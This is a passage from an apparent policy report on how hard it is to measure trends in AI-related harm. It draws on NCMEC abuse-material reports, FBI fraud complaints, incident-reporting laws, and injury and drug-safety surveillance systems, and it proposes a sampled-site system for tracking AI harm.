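About 330,000 reports remain without Amazon's. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material, the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000. Only 7,000 reports, about one in 200 of the original total, clearly involve a user who made or held such material. An advocate, a journalist and a company lawyer could each pick a different number from this table and call it the number of AI abuse reports.

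Excluding Amazon's reports, the hotline received about 105,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. OpenAI sent 75,000 of the 105,000. Reports from companies other than Amazon therefore increased sharply. It is harder to tell whether the material itself increased, because the totals for 2023 and 2024 have no breakdown like the one above. The figures do not support Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material.

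Even the size of the increase is uncertain. The 330,000 reports are nearly five times the 2024 total, but Pfefferkorn reports that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If all of those carried the AI label, and so were included in the 2024 total, the other companies' reports grew about ninefold.

The 2023 and 2024 figures are also hard to compare, because NCMEC only added a field for flagging files as AI-generated to its reporting form in October 2023. Companies had no standard way to flag them for most of that year, so some of the 14-fold rise in 2024 may come from companies labelling the kind of material they had previously reported without a label. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

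Companies also use the field inconsistently. Amazon ticked the AI box for photographs of real abuse, while other companies left many AI-generated files unflagged. By the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff had classified 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged about 11,000. The staff's classifications are the better basis for a trend because the same organisation looks at files from every company. They would still depend on how many files the staff have time to review and how well they can recognise AI images as the technology improves.

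The hotline's other figures show how a change in the law can increase reporting. In 2024, Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking. Online platforms sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC attributes the increase directly to the law and regards the new figure as closer to the truth. The reports can't show whether trafficking also increased.

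The number of reports to the hotline also depends on decisions at a few firms. Just over 300 companies reported anything in 2025, and five supplied more than 75% of all reports. Counting files instead of reports doesn't help much, because people share the same material repeatedly. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Each time someone shares such an image it harms the child again, but the number of files is a poor measure of the number of children. NCMEC also counts the victims of AI-generated material whom investigators have identified, more than 275 so far, but that number depends on how many cases police have time to pursue.

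### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints about online crime from the US public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints labelled "AI Related", a label the agency had not used in 2023 or 2024. People filed 22,364 such complaints in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). Years can't be compared until the 2026 figures are published, which should happen in spring 2027.

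The label applies when a complaint contains a reference to AI, which the victim usually has to supply. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptions such as the type of crime, but the definition doesn't require anyone to establish that the criminal used AI. A man who lost his savings to a fake AI trading program would count even if a person had written every message to him. If a bookkeeper sent money after a call from a perfect AI imitation of her boss's voice, her complaint would not count unless she came to suspect a fake.

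Investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because some of the other frauds may not have used AI.

The label depends on what victims notice, so the count could fall while the fraud gets worse. If cloned voices become more convincing, for example, fewer victims will mention AI. Public warnings have the opposite effect. In September 2025 the FBI and a bankers' foundation published a guide to spotting deepfake scams, which use AI-generated imitations of real people. If the guide works, some people will avoid being cheated, but those who are cheated will be more likely to mention AI.

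The same problem affects comparisons between groups. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to recognise it. Older people filed only 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but accounted for 39% of the losses, so the number of complaints and the amount of money lost could follow quite different trends.

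Trends for a single type of fraud will be even less reliable, because the FBI's counts of AI-related complaints by type of crime add up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 total.

### Attempts to measure the harm rate of misuse

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and fraud with cloned voices. They declined to classify the scams or the cyberattacks, and could classify voice-clone fraud only with a weak measure of exposure.

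For the investment scams, they started with complaints to the FBI about all kinds of investment fraud, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. They assumed that AI's part in these frauds had probably grown too. To estimate the number of victims, they used research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about companies, so each complaint would represent about 20 victims.

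The growth factor is still 1.5 after this correction, which is right only if victims were equally likely to complain in both years. If the share who complained rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by half even if the number of victims had stayed the same.

Exposure was the larger problem, since nobody records how often scammers approach people. Mengesha and colleagues quote related figures from security companies, which show a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide from 2023 to 2024 and a 14-fold rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres from 2024 to 2025. Dividing the 1.5-fold growth in complaints by these increases suggests that harm per attempt fell by about 60% using the first figure and almost 90% using the second. However, neither of the companies' figures measures approaches to American investors, and the first covers the wrong years. Mengesha and colleagues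 think it more likely than not that attempts are growing faster than harm, which would mean that people are learning to avoid the scams, but they thought the evidence too weak to say so in the classification.

For cyberattacks, the question was how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered a data breach after an AI-enabled attack. The main source was the telecoms company Verizon, whose yearly reports combine cases from police, insurers and forensic investigators. Verizon counted 117 breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 the next year. In the financial sector as a whole, the count rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in about 70% of these cases, and the organisations that send it cases change every year, so the fall at large firms could easily be noise.

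Verizon's records also leave out most failed attacks, because firms tend to call in outside investigators when they have lost data and to deal with other attacks themselves. Of the incidents that Verizon recorded at large financial firms, about 87% were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. Those percentages would be lower if the records included every attack.

Verizon's figures for the sector don't show which attackers used AI either. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attackers now do, because security firms describe AI as a routine aid to existing methods. The assumption is reasonable, but it means counting every breach as AI-enabled, so the count would rise and fall with cybercrime in general, whatever AI contributed.

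For voice cloning, the exposure measure counted everyone at risk, a number that hardly changes from year to year, rather than the people fraudsters targeted. A rise in the rate could therefore mean that cloned voices had become more persuasive or that fraudsters were making more calls. Banks might need to improve identity checks in the first case, and telephone companies might need to block calls in the second.

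Financial firms have to disclose many breaches to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues think that government agencies may already have enough data to classify the trend in cyberattacks.

### Account bans and insurance claims

AI companies also look for misuse themselves. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users or groups it had confirmed as malicious between March 2025 and February 2026. Mengesha and colleagues report that the typical one had asked for help with about 15 different attack techniques. Such data is very useful for understanding how criminals use AI, but the total is less useful for measuring a trend because it counts only those whom Anthropic's investigators found.

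The number of accounts that a company bans for abuse is a product of three things:

accounts banned = abusive accounts × share detected × share of those that the company bans

Suppose a company has 10,000 abusive accounts, detects 10% of them and bans those 1,000. The next year it has only 5,000 abusive accounts, but a new detection system finds 40% of them. Bans double to 2,000 even though the number of abusive accounts has halved. The company could cite the increase as proof of its diligence, and a critic could cite it as proof that the product had become more dangerous. Ban counts can also overstate the number of offenders, because one person who opens five new accounts can be banned six times.

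Reports to the child-abuse hotline work the same way. OpenAI filed about 80 times as many in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2024, according to a Wired estimate in MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. Use of advanced AI was growing about 4.5-fold a year by Trout and colleagues' index, so growth in use probably explains only a small part of the rise. The rest could come from better detection, a stricter policy on what to report, new features that people could misuse, or more attempts per user.

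A fall in the amount of abuse a company reports is also hard to interpret. The company may have deterred abusers, or it may have cut its team of investigators. Abusers may also have switched to models they can download and run on their own computers, where no company can see what they do. Every large AI company could then report less abuse while the total amount of abuse stayed the same or grew.

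Companies could reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of conversations every month under the same written rules. The share that broke the rules would then no longer depend on how many suspicious accounts the company chose to investigate. OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking is closer to this kind of figure than to a count of bans.

Insurance claims would avoid some of these difficulties. A business that has lost money wants to file a claim, and the insurer knows how many customers it covers, which gives a rough measure of exposure. But Trout and colleagues explain that most AI losses currently fall under existing policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability. If an AI agent gives a client bad advice, the claim may look like any other claim for professional error.

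Insurers have also begun to exclude AI losses from some policies. A business with such a policy bears the loss itself, so AI claims could fall even if AI losses do not. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents with standard classifications. To show a trend in harm, the database would also have to record which policies covered AI losses each year.

### Asking the public directly

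Criminologists have long had the same difficulty with ordinary crime. Police records leave out crimes that victims don't report, and the count rises when victims become more willing to come forward. Many governments therefore also run victim surveys. Interviewers ask a random sample of residents whether they have experienced particular crimes in the past year and whether they told the police. Researchers use the answers to estimate the total number of crimes and the probability that a victim reports one.

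Surveys could show whether a rise in reported AI harm comes from more harm or more reporting, which police figures alone cannot show. Suppose complaints to the police about sexual deepfakes double in a year. If a survey finds that 1% of adults were victims in both years, but the share of victims who complained rose from 5% to 10%, the extra complaints came from more reporting. If the share who complained stayed at 5% but the share of adults who were victims rose from 1% to 2%, the harm itself doubled.

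Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms common enough to detect in the general population, such as sexual deepfakes. They recommend surveys along with company data for harms too private for people to report, such as harmful conversations about suicide. Their fraud estimate shows why researchers have to repeat the surveys. They had to use the figure of 4.8% for both 2024 and 2025, although it comes from research done between 2005 and 2017, before anyone could clone a voice with a cheap app.

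Surveys can measure rare harms only with very large samples. If 2% of people experience a harm each year, a random survey of 10,000 people will find about 200 victims, with a margin of error of roughly 27. A fall to 100 the next year would be a clear decline. If the harm affects one person in 1,000, the same survey will find about ten victims, and a fall to five could easily be chance. General surveys are therefore unsuitable for tracking most deaths and wrongful arrests.

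A survey's wording matters as much as its sample size. Asking respondents whether anyone has *ever* made a sexual deepfake of them can't reveal a recent decline, because a person harmed in 2024 will still answer yes in 2030. Asking about the past 12 months avoids this. Asking whether respondents know a victim produces a higher figure, since 30 classmates may all be thinking of the same girl. That figure would also rise if news of each case spread further, even if the number of victims stayed the same.

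In surveys, as in police complaints, people can only report what they know about. Someone whose deepfake circulates in a private chat may never find out, and a rejected job applicant can't tell whether software made the decision. For fraud, asking whether a caller pretended to be a relative would be more reliable than asking whether the caller used AI. The answers would include fraud committed without AI, but they wouldn't change just because the public had learned to recognise cloned voices.

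### What the new reporting laws will produce

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to notify national authorities of serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category for uses such as hiring. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these reports will lead to individual investigations, but no one is required to combine or publish them. They also say the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. Unless a regulator chooses to publish yearly totals, outsiders will have no European trend to examine.

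The American laws on advanced AI are narrower: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. Neither requires the incident reports to be made public, though SB 53 provides for an anonymized yearly summary. Events this severe should be so rare that even a complete list would be little help in identifying a trend. A rise from two reports one year to four the next could easily be chance. The reports will also exclude nearly all the fraud, abuse images and bad medical advice that affect people now.

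From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The office must post the data online. This count measures how often a safeguard is used rather than how often users are harmed, so an operator whose chatbot ignored every suicidal user would report zero. The count will rise if more people use the chatbots, if more users are in distress, or if operators make their systems quicker to suggest a helpline.

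Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incidents to be reported as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts China as one, because a 2023 regulation there requires AI companies to report illegal content to the government. Whether this is incident reporting depends on the definition, since content can be illegal without injuring anyone.

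Reports will probably increase in the first years of any compulsory scheme as companies learn what to report, much as the trafficking figures did. Fines for failing to report encourage companies to report more, while fear of being punished for what they report gives them a reason to interpret the rules narrowly and report less. According to the same paper, few reporting systems both hold companies responsible and help an industry learn from its mistakes, because the two aims call for opposite designs.

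Measuring a trend from such reports requires estimating what share of incidents companies report, which has been done in aviation. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten other sources contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. The AI laws rely mainly on companies to report on themselves, so regulators will have few independent reports to check the companies' reports against.

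## What product-injury and drug-safety surveillance teaches

Safety agencies were working with incomplete reports of harm long before AI. Some rely on *passive surveillance*, waiting for people or companies to send reports. Others use *active surveillance*, looking for cases in a defined population or at a fixed sample of sites. The United States has both, and researchers have sometimes used both to study the same product.

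### From an emergency room record to a national estimate

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) estimates how many people American emergency departments treat each year for injuries involving consumer products, such as toys and lawn mowers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a small federal agency, has run it since the 1970s. According to CPSC (2026), only about 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments take part.

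This small group of hospitals can represent the whole country because it is a *probability sample*, in which every hospital has a known chance of selection. The CPSC sorts hospitals into groups, or *strata*, by location and annual emergency visits, with children's hospitals in a stratum of their own. It then draws a sample from each stratum.

Griffin (2026), in *Modernization or Misstep*, describes how a coordinator at a participating hospital reads all of the day's emergency records and selects those that meet the CPSC's criteria. The coordinator then enters the patient's age, a short account of the accident and a code for the product. The codes are specific enough that walk-behind and riding mowers have different ones.

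Each case then receives a weight, the number of cases in the country that it represents. In the simplest design, the weight is the number of hospitals in the stratum divided by the number of those hospitals in the sample. The table shows this calculation for injuries from robotic lawn mowers in a hypothetical country.

| Stratum | Hospitals | Hospitals in sample | Weight | Injuries recorded | Estimated injuries |
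|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospitals | 200 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Small hospitals | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Children's hospitals | 50 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 1,250 | 45 | | 130 | 2,500 |

Small hospitals supply less than a quarter of the recorded injuries but 60% of the estimate. If 20 of the patients at large hospitals had gone to small ones instead, the sample would still contain 130 injuries, but the estimate would be 3,300. For this reason the CPSC warns against comparing unweighted counts.

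A different sample of hospitals would have given a somewhat different estimate. The CPSC expresses this uncertainty as a *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard error divided by the estimate. With a CV of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval for the mower injuries is:

2,500 ± 1.96 × 2,500 × 0.20 = 2,500 ± 980

The true number probably lies between 1,520 and 3,480, so an estimate of 2,000 the next year would be weak evidence of a decline.

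The CPSC's website gives no estimate if the figure is below 1,200, if it rests on fewer than 20 cases, or if the CV exceeds 33%. The mower estimate passes all three tests. A search limited to children under five would return no estimate, because only 15 cases were recorded.

These limits matter most for new products. *Micromobility Products-Related Deaths, Injuries, and Hazard Patterns* (Tark, 2026) gives no estimate of electric bicycle injuries for any single year from 2017 to 2021 because the coefficients of variation were too high. It estimates an average of 6,300 injuries a year over the whole period. A new product can therefore injure thousands of people a year for several years before NEISS can show a year-to-year trend.

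NEISS also records the product involved in an injury, which may not have caused it. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*, a summary of NEISS data, lists 3.1 million injuries in 2024 involving stairs, ramps, landings and floors. Many of the people injured would have fallen whatever the floor was like.

### Electric scooters, by the injury and by the ride

Tark's estimate for electric scooters rose from about 10,500 injuries in 2017 to 79,300 in 2024. Over the same period, hoverboard injuries fell from about 22,900 to 10,600. NEISS doesn't record how much people ride, so its figures can't show whether the risk to each rider changed.

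In Tampere, Finland, researchers could answer this kind of question because the scooter rental companies shared their ride data. *Association of Nighttime Speed Limits and Electric Scooter–Related Injuries* (Liukkonen, Aarnikko and colleagues, 2023) combined those data with records from the only hospital in the area with a round-the-clock trauma centre.

| | Summer 2019 | Summer 2022 | Growth factor |
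|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 76 | 245 | 3.2 |
| Rides | 448,734 | 1,413,074 | 3.1 |
| Kilometres ridden | 1.35 million | 2.35 million | 1.7 |
| Injuries per 100,000 rides | 16.9 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Injuries per 100,000 km | 5.6 | 10.4 | 1.9 |

Injuries and rides both more than tripled, and the injury risk per ride barely changed. The risk per kilometre nearly doubled because the average ride fell from 3.0 to 1.7 kilometres.

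Even these data have gaps. The rental companies' figures leave out rides on privately owned scooters, which some of the patients may have been riding. The share of patients who came to the hospital late also rose, from 12% to 28%. Some of them may have had minor injuries that riders in 2019 would have treated at home, in which case part of the increase came from people being more willing to seek care.

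*Incidence of Emergency Department Visits for Electric Rental Scooters* (Williams, Bitter and colleagues, 2022) found 221 patients at two St. Louis hospitals over 17 months, or 2.1 for every 10,000 trips. Monthly visits closely followed monthly rides, with a correlation of 0.95. The two rental companies supplied the ride data under agreements that barred the researchers from publishing the number of trips, but readers can estimate it by dividing 221 by the published rate, which gives about 1.05 million.

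Finding the patients was also difficult because hospitals had no diagnosis code for electric scooter injuries. The researchers searched medical notes for "scooter" and the company names Lime and Bird, and asked the treating clinicians about 16 unclear cases. *E-scooter related injuries* describes a larger search, by software, of 36 million medical notes. It found 115 injuries per million trips, compared with 210 in St. Louis, though the difference may partly reflect how each study found its patients.

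According to Streetsblog USA (2026), an industry group of four European rental companies reported that electric bicycle injuries per million trips fell by around 18% between 2024 and 2025, while trips rose by 72%. These figures imply that total injuries rose by about 41% even though the injury rate fell.

### When the measuring system changes

The product codes in NEISS have to be updated as the market changes. Before 2020, NEISS had one code for powered scooters and another for unpowered ones, so a coordinator whose record listed only "scooter" had to guess. The CPSC then added a code for unspecified scooters and began contacting patients to find out what they had been riding. In 2024 it completed 31 interviews about unspecified scooters and found that 16 of the scooters were electric.

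Electric bicycles were harder to identify. Tark reports that interviews confirmed 88 cases as electric bicycle injuries, 53 of which coordinators had coded as ordinary bicycles. But of the 2,451 scooter cases the CPSC selected for follow-up in 2024, it completed interviews for only 225, so it had to adjust the results for differences between people who responded and those who did not.

The agency also changes its sample of hospitals occasionally. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* describes an expansion from 65 hospitals to 91 in 1991, which brought in about 40% more cases a year. A raw count of injuries would have jumped, but the weights adjust for the larger sample. When the CPSC revised the sample again in 2024, it recalculated the weights for 2017 to 2023 to make the older estimates comparable with the new ones.

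Recent cuts and reforms may be harder to correct for. From 2000, the All Injury Program of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for some NEISS hospitals to record all injuries, whether or not a product was involved. Layoffs at the CDC ended the program in April 2025. A source told Carrier Management (2025) that the change would reduce the data NEISS collects by between 20% and 65%. The CDC had not restarted the program by July 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*.

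This loss matters for AI because the product system excludes suicide attempts by adults, and the All Injury Program would have been a natural place to ask whether a chatbot had contributed to an attempt.

The CPSC also lost nearly one in five of its career employees in the first 16 months of the second Trump administration, KFF Health News calculated. The budget proposed for 2026 would have cut the agency's funding from $150.9 million to $135 million and its full-time staff from 534 to 459, according to Bicycle Retailer (2025).

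In July 2026 the CPSC announced a replacement for NEISS, called NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully in effect by the start of 2027. About 100 hospitals in all 50 states would send electronic records to a contractor, Konza Health, which would pass on the injury records the CPSC needs. The agency would then use AI to check the data and look for patterns. There is a good case for modernising, since the old system has no hospitals in 14 states and produces tens of thousands of errors a year, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

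Hospitals objected to how the CPSC went about it. Konza told them they had to take part and asked for records that included patients' names and addresses. The American Hospital Association's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Agenda and Priorities FY 2027 and/or 2028* (2026) welcomed automation but asked the agency to keep participation voluntary, collect only the data it needs and let the public comment first. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, had already declined to take part when the CPSC's acting chairman said in August that participation would stay voluntary.

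Injury counts from 2027 onward probably won't be comparable with earlier ones, because the hospitals will be different and software will do much of the coordinators' work. The coordinators also helped hospital staff learn which details of an accident to write down. If recorded injuries fall that year, products may have become safer or the software may have missed cases. The CPSC could measure the difference between the two systems by running both in the same hospitals for a year, but its July announcement describes only a replacement.

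### Why reports of drug reactions mislead

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected drug reactions in a passive system, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA and the CDC run a similar system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Doctors, patients and companies send in reports, and nobody has to prove that the product caused the reaction. The systems contain no record of people who took the product and had no problem.

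Passive reporting systems miss most harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with better records. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The share varies greatly with the type of harm. *The Reporting Sensitivities of Two Passive Surveillance Systems for Vaccine Adverse Events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995) estimated that VAERS received reports of 72% of polio cases caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A doctor who sees polio in a recently vaccinated child will probably report it, while few parents or doctors report a rash.

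Publicity can change these shares quickly. In 2023, reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, received wide attention. *Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide*, a study of European data, suggests that safety alerts may have prompted doctors and patients to report events they would otherwise have ignored. Reports about AI chatbots and suicide could surge in the same way after a widely publicized lawsuit.

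Analysts can't calculate a harm rate from these reports, so they often use *disproportionality analysis* to check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. In an invented example, 1,000 reports are about a new drug and 100,000 are about all other drugs.

| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | Reports of other reactions |
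|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

reporting odds ratio = (20 / 980) / (1,000 / 99,000) = 2.0

The odds that a report mentions suicidal thoughts are twice as high for the new drug, which would usually be a reason to investigate. But this ratio can change even when the drug is just as dangerous as before. It rises to 6.1 if news coverage prompts 40 more reports of suicidal thoughts, and falls to 0.4 if patients instead send in 4,000 more reports of nausea.

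Studies of semaglutide and related drugs, known as GLP-1 drugs, also conflicted. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found a signal of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide and called for urgent clarification. *Postmarket safety profile of suicide/self-injury for GLP-1 receptor agonist* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analysed 534 cases in FAERS and found a ratio of only 0.16 for the whole class.

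The reporting odds ratio of 0.16 is probably low because people mostly report these drugs for other problems, such as nausea. If it measured risk, it would mean that the drugs prevented about five in six cases of suicidal behaviour and self-injury. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, another study of FAERS, found a ratio of 18.1 for completed suicide with liraglutide, an older drug in the class, but from very few cases. Such ratios can't show that a harm is declining. The paper cautions that they do not estimate how often a reaction occurs or show whether the drug causes it.

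### Systems that know who was exposed

In January 2024 the FDA said that the FAERS reports on GLP-1 drugs often contained too little information to show a clear link with suicidal thoughts. It had found no link in clinical trials either, but there were too few cases to rule out a small risk.

According to the HMP Global Learning Network, the FDA then combined 91 trials with 107,910 participants and found no increase in risk among those who received GLP-1 drugs. It also compared new users of these drugs with users of another class of diabetes drug, in a study of 2,243,138 patients. That study used Sentinel, the FDA's active surveillance system, which draws on insurance claims that show which patients received a drug and what later happened to them. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal behaviour from the drugs' labels.

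The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and several large healthcare organisations set up in 1990, does similar work for vaccines. It uses the medical records of everyone those organisations cover, vaccinated or not. Klein and colleagues (2010) used it to compare a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine with separate injections of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and the chickenpox vaccine. The combined vaccine caused about one additional fever-related seizure for every 2,300 doses. They could not have calculated that number from VAERS, because they needed counts of all the doses and nearly all the seizures.

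Passive reports are still useful for noticing problems that nobody thought to look for. In 1999, a small cluster of VAERS reports led the CDC to suspend its recommendation of a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed that the vaccine could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction. Public AI incident trackers can give similar early warnings, but measuring how common a problem is, or whether it is declining, requires a source that covers the people exposed.

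### What records of AI medical devices contain

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. These reports may be the closest thing to official safety records for a broad group of AI products.

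Reports about medical devices often fail to show whether AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 (25%), but another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The true share of reports in which AI might have contributed could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%. If manufacturers began writing fuller reports, the recorded number of AI-related events could more than double even if no device became more dangerous.

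A few products can also dominate the total. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices that use AI. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, so a trend in the total would mostly reflect those products. Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting system is poorly suited to a fault typical of AI, in which a device loses accuracy because its patients differ from those in its training data. With this fault, there is no single failure that would prompt someone to file a report.

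Recalls are another source of evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This timing helps in deciding when to watch a device most closely, but a recall may follow many injuries or none, and an increase in recalls may reflect better monitoring rather than more harm.

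Neither source records how many scans the software read. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later without anyone checking what the program showed. The records also exclude software that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, so a person who follows a general chatbot's advice about medicines would not normally appear in them.

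### A sample of sites for AI harm

An AI version of NEISS would start with a probability sample of the places where victims seek help or authorities investigate harm. Staff at each site would ask the same questions about every case of a chosen type, whether or not anyone suspected AI. This would avoid the main weakness of the FBI's figures on AI-related complaints, which depend on victims mentioning AI themselves.

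| Site | Cases to check | What to find out | Who would be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Self-harm, poisonings | Whether the patient had discussed it with a chatbot, and what the reply was | People who don't seek treatment |
| Crisis lines | A random sample of contacts | Whether a chatbot had encouraged or discouraged the caller from seeking help | People who never call |
| Coroners | Suicides, accidental poisonings | Whether the person's devices hold relevant conversations | People whose phones are locked or whose chats are gone |
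| Police fraud units | All fraud complaints | Whether a recording or message shows signs of AI | Victims who don't complain |

The standard form would need a field for AI involvement with at least four options: yes, no, unknown and not asked. Combining the last three would hide changes in how often staff ask. The form should also record the product, the date and time of use, and what the AI did, such as giving advice or imitating a relative.

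Interviewers could then follow up a random sample of the answers, as the CPSC does for scooters. Suppose the hospitals check 1,000 cases of self-harm in a year. Staff record that AI was involved in 20, was not involved in 800, and may or may not have been involved in 180. Interviewers contact 90 of the 180 unknown cases and find AI involvement in nine, which suggests 18 in all. They also contact 100 of the 800 "no" cases and find one, which suggests eight. The corrected total is:

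20 + 18 + 8 = 46

If staff ask more carefully the next year and record 40 cases, the raw figure doubles. The corrected figure may not change, because the interviewers would find fewer missed cases. But the correction is rough, because one more case among the 100 "no" interviews would add eight to the total, and many people will refuse an interview about self-harm.

As with floors in NEISS, a chatbot's involvement in an injury would not show that the chatbot caused it. If most people use chatbots, many patients will have used one shortly before they were hurt, whatever the cause. Hospitals could ask patients with unrelated injuries about their chatbot use and compare the answers, but showing causation would take further work.

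The sites would supply cases, and the companies would have to supply data on use. They could do this as Sentinel does, without collecting everyone's records in one place. The FDA sends the same program to the organisations that hold the data, and each runs it on its own computers and returns summary results. An independent body could likewise send AI companies a program that samples conversations, classifies them under fixed rules and returns monthly totals by region and age group, so no outsider would need to read the conversations. The body would have to publish the totals so that other researchers would not face the restrictions that Williams and colleagues did. Auditors would have to check that each company had run the program on a random sample.

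When the program's classifier improves, analysts would want to run the new version on old conversations to keep the totals comparable over time, but privacy rules may require companies to delete those conversations. Analysts could instead run both versions on the same month's sample before switching, and use the difference to adjust the earlier totals.

Chats about suicide are at least as sensitive as emergency records, and the dispute over NEISS-R shows how easily an agency can lose hospitals' trust. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) points out that Konza promised in its proposed contract to delete identifiable records after 30 days, while the CPSC's acting chairman spoke of keeping some contact details for up to six months. A surveillance system for AI harm would need to settle its data-retention rules before recruiting its first site. It would need patients' contact details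 only for follow-up interviews, which in NEISS involve less than 1% of cases.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a different system that would combine compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports from professionals and the public. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, so they want a standard form and an independent agency to investigate serious cases. The system would help explain individual failures and find new kinds of harm. But most of its data would still come from passive surveillance, so it would be little help in measuring trends in harm.

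### Where AI differs from scooters and drugs

A drug keeps the same formula for years, and a scooter model usually stays the same from one month to the next, but an AI company may change its chatbot every few weeks, sometimes without changing the chatbot's name. If the sites recorded the date and time of use, the company could work out which version a patient had used. But if the sites found 60 cases in a year and the product changed every month, each version would have about five cases, far below the CPSC's minimum of 20. The system might show that harm from chatbots in general had declined, but not which update had helped.

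People harmed by AI also often don't know they were exposed to it. An injured rider, by contrast, knows she was on a scooter, and a pharmacy records which drug it dispensed. If a fraud victim never suspects a cloned voice, follow-up interviews can't correct her answer about whether AI was involved. To find out, fraud units would need recordings, which most victims don't have.

Other harms, such as wrongful rejections by hiring software, never reach any of these sites. To find them, researchers could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or age and compare the results.

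The hardest feature of Sentinel to copy is its link between each person's exposure and later health. Insurers know both which drugs a patient received and whether she went to hospital. Chatbot companies know who used their products but not who was later hospitalised, and hospitals don't know which of their patients used chatbots. Researchers could recruit volunteers to share both kinds of record, but these volunteers would probably differ from other users, and a very large number would have to join before the data included enough suicide attempts to show a trend.

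## Choosing a measure of exposure

AI companies hold detailed records of how people use their products, but even an analyst who could see all of them would have to choose a measure of exposure. For the same harms, the rate can rise, stay flat or fall depending on whether she divides by users, messages, dollars or residents.

### Opportunities for one kind of harm

Road-safety researchers have argued about exposure for decades. *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts*, a US Federal Highway Administration review of pedestrian and cyclist safety research, finds broad agreement that exposure means opportunities for a certain type of accident. But researchers have used at least ten measures of it, including distance walked, hours walked, streets crossed, and the number of pedestrians multiplied by the number of vehicles. Some have asked whether a pedestrian who crosses an empty street is exposed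 at all.

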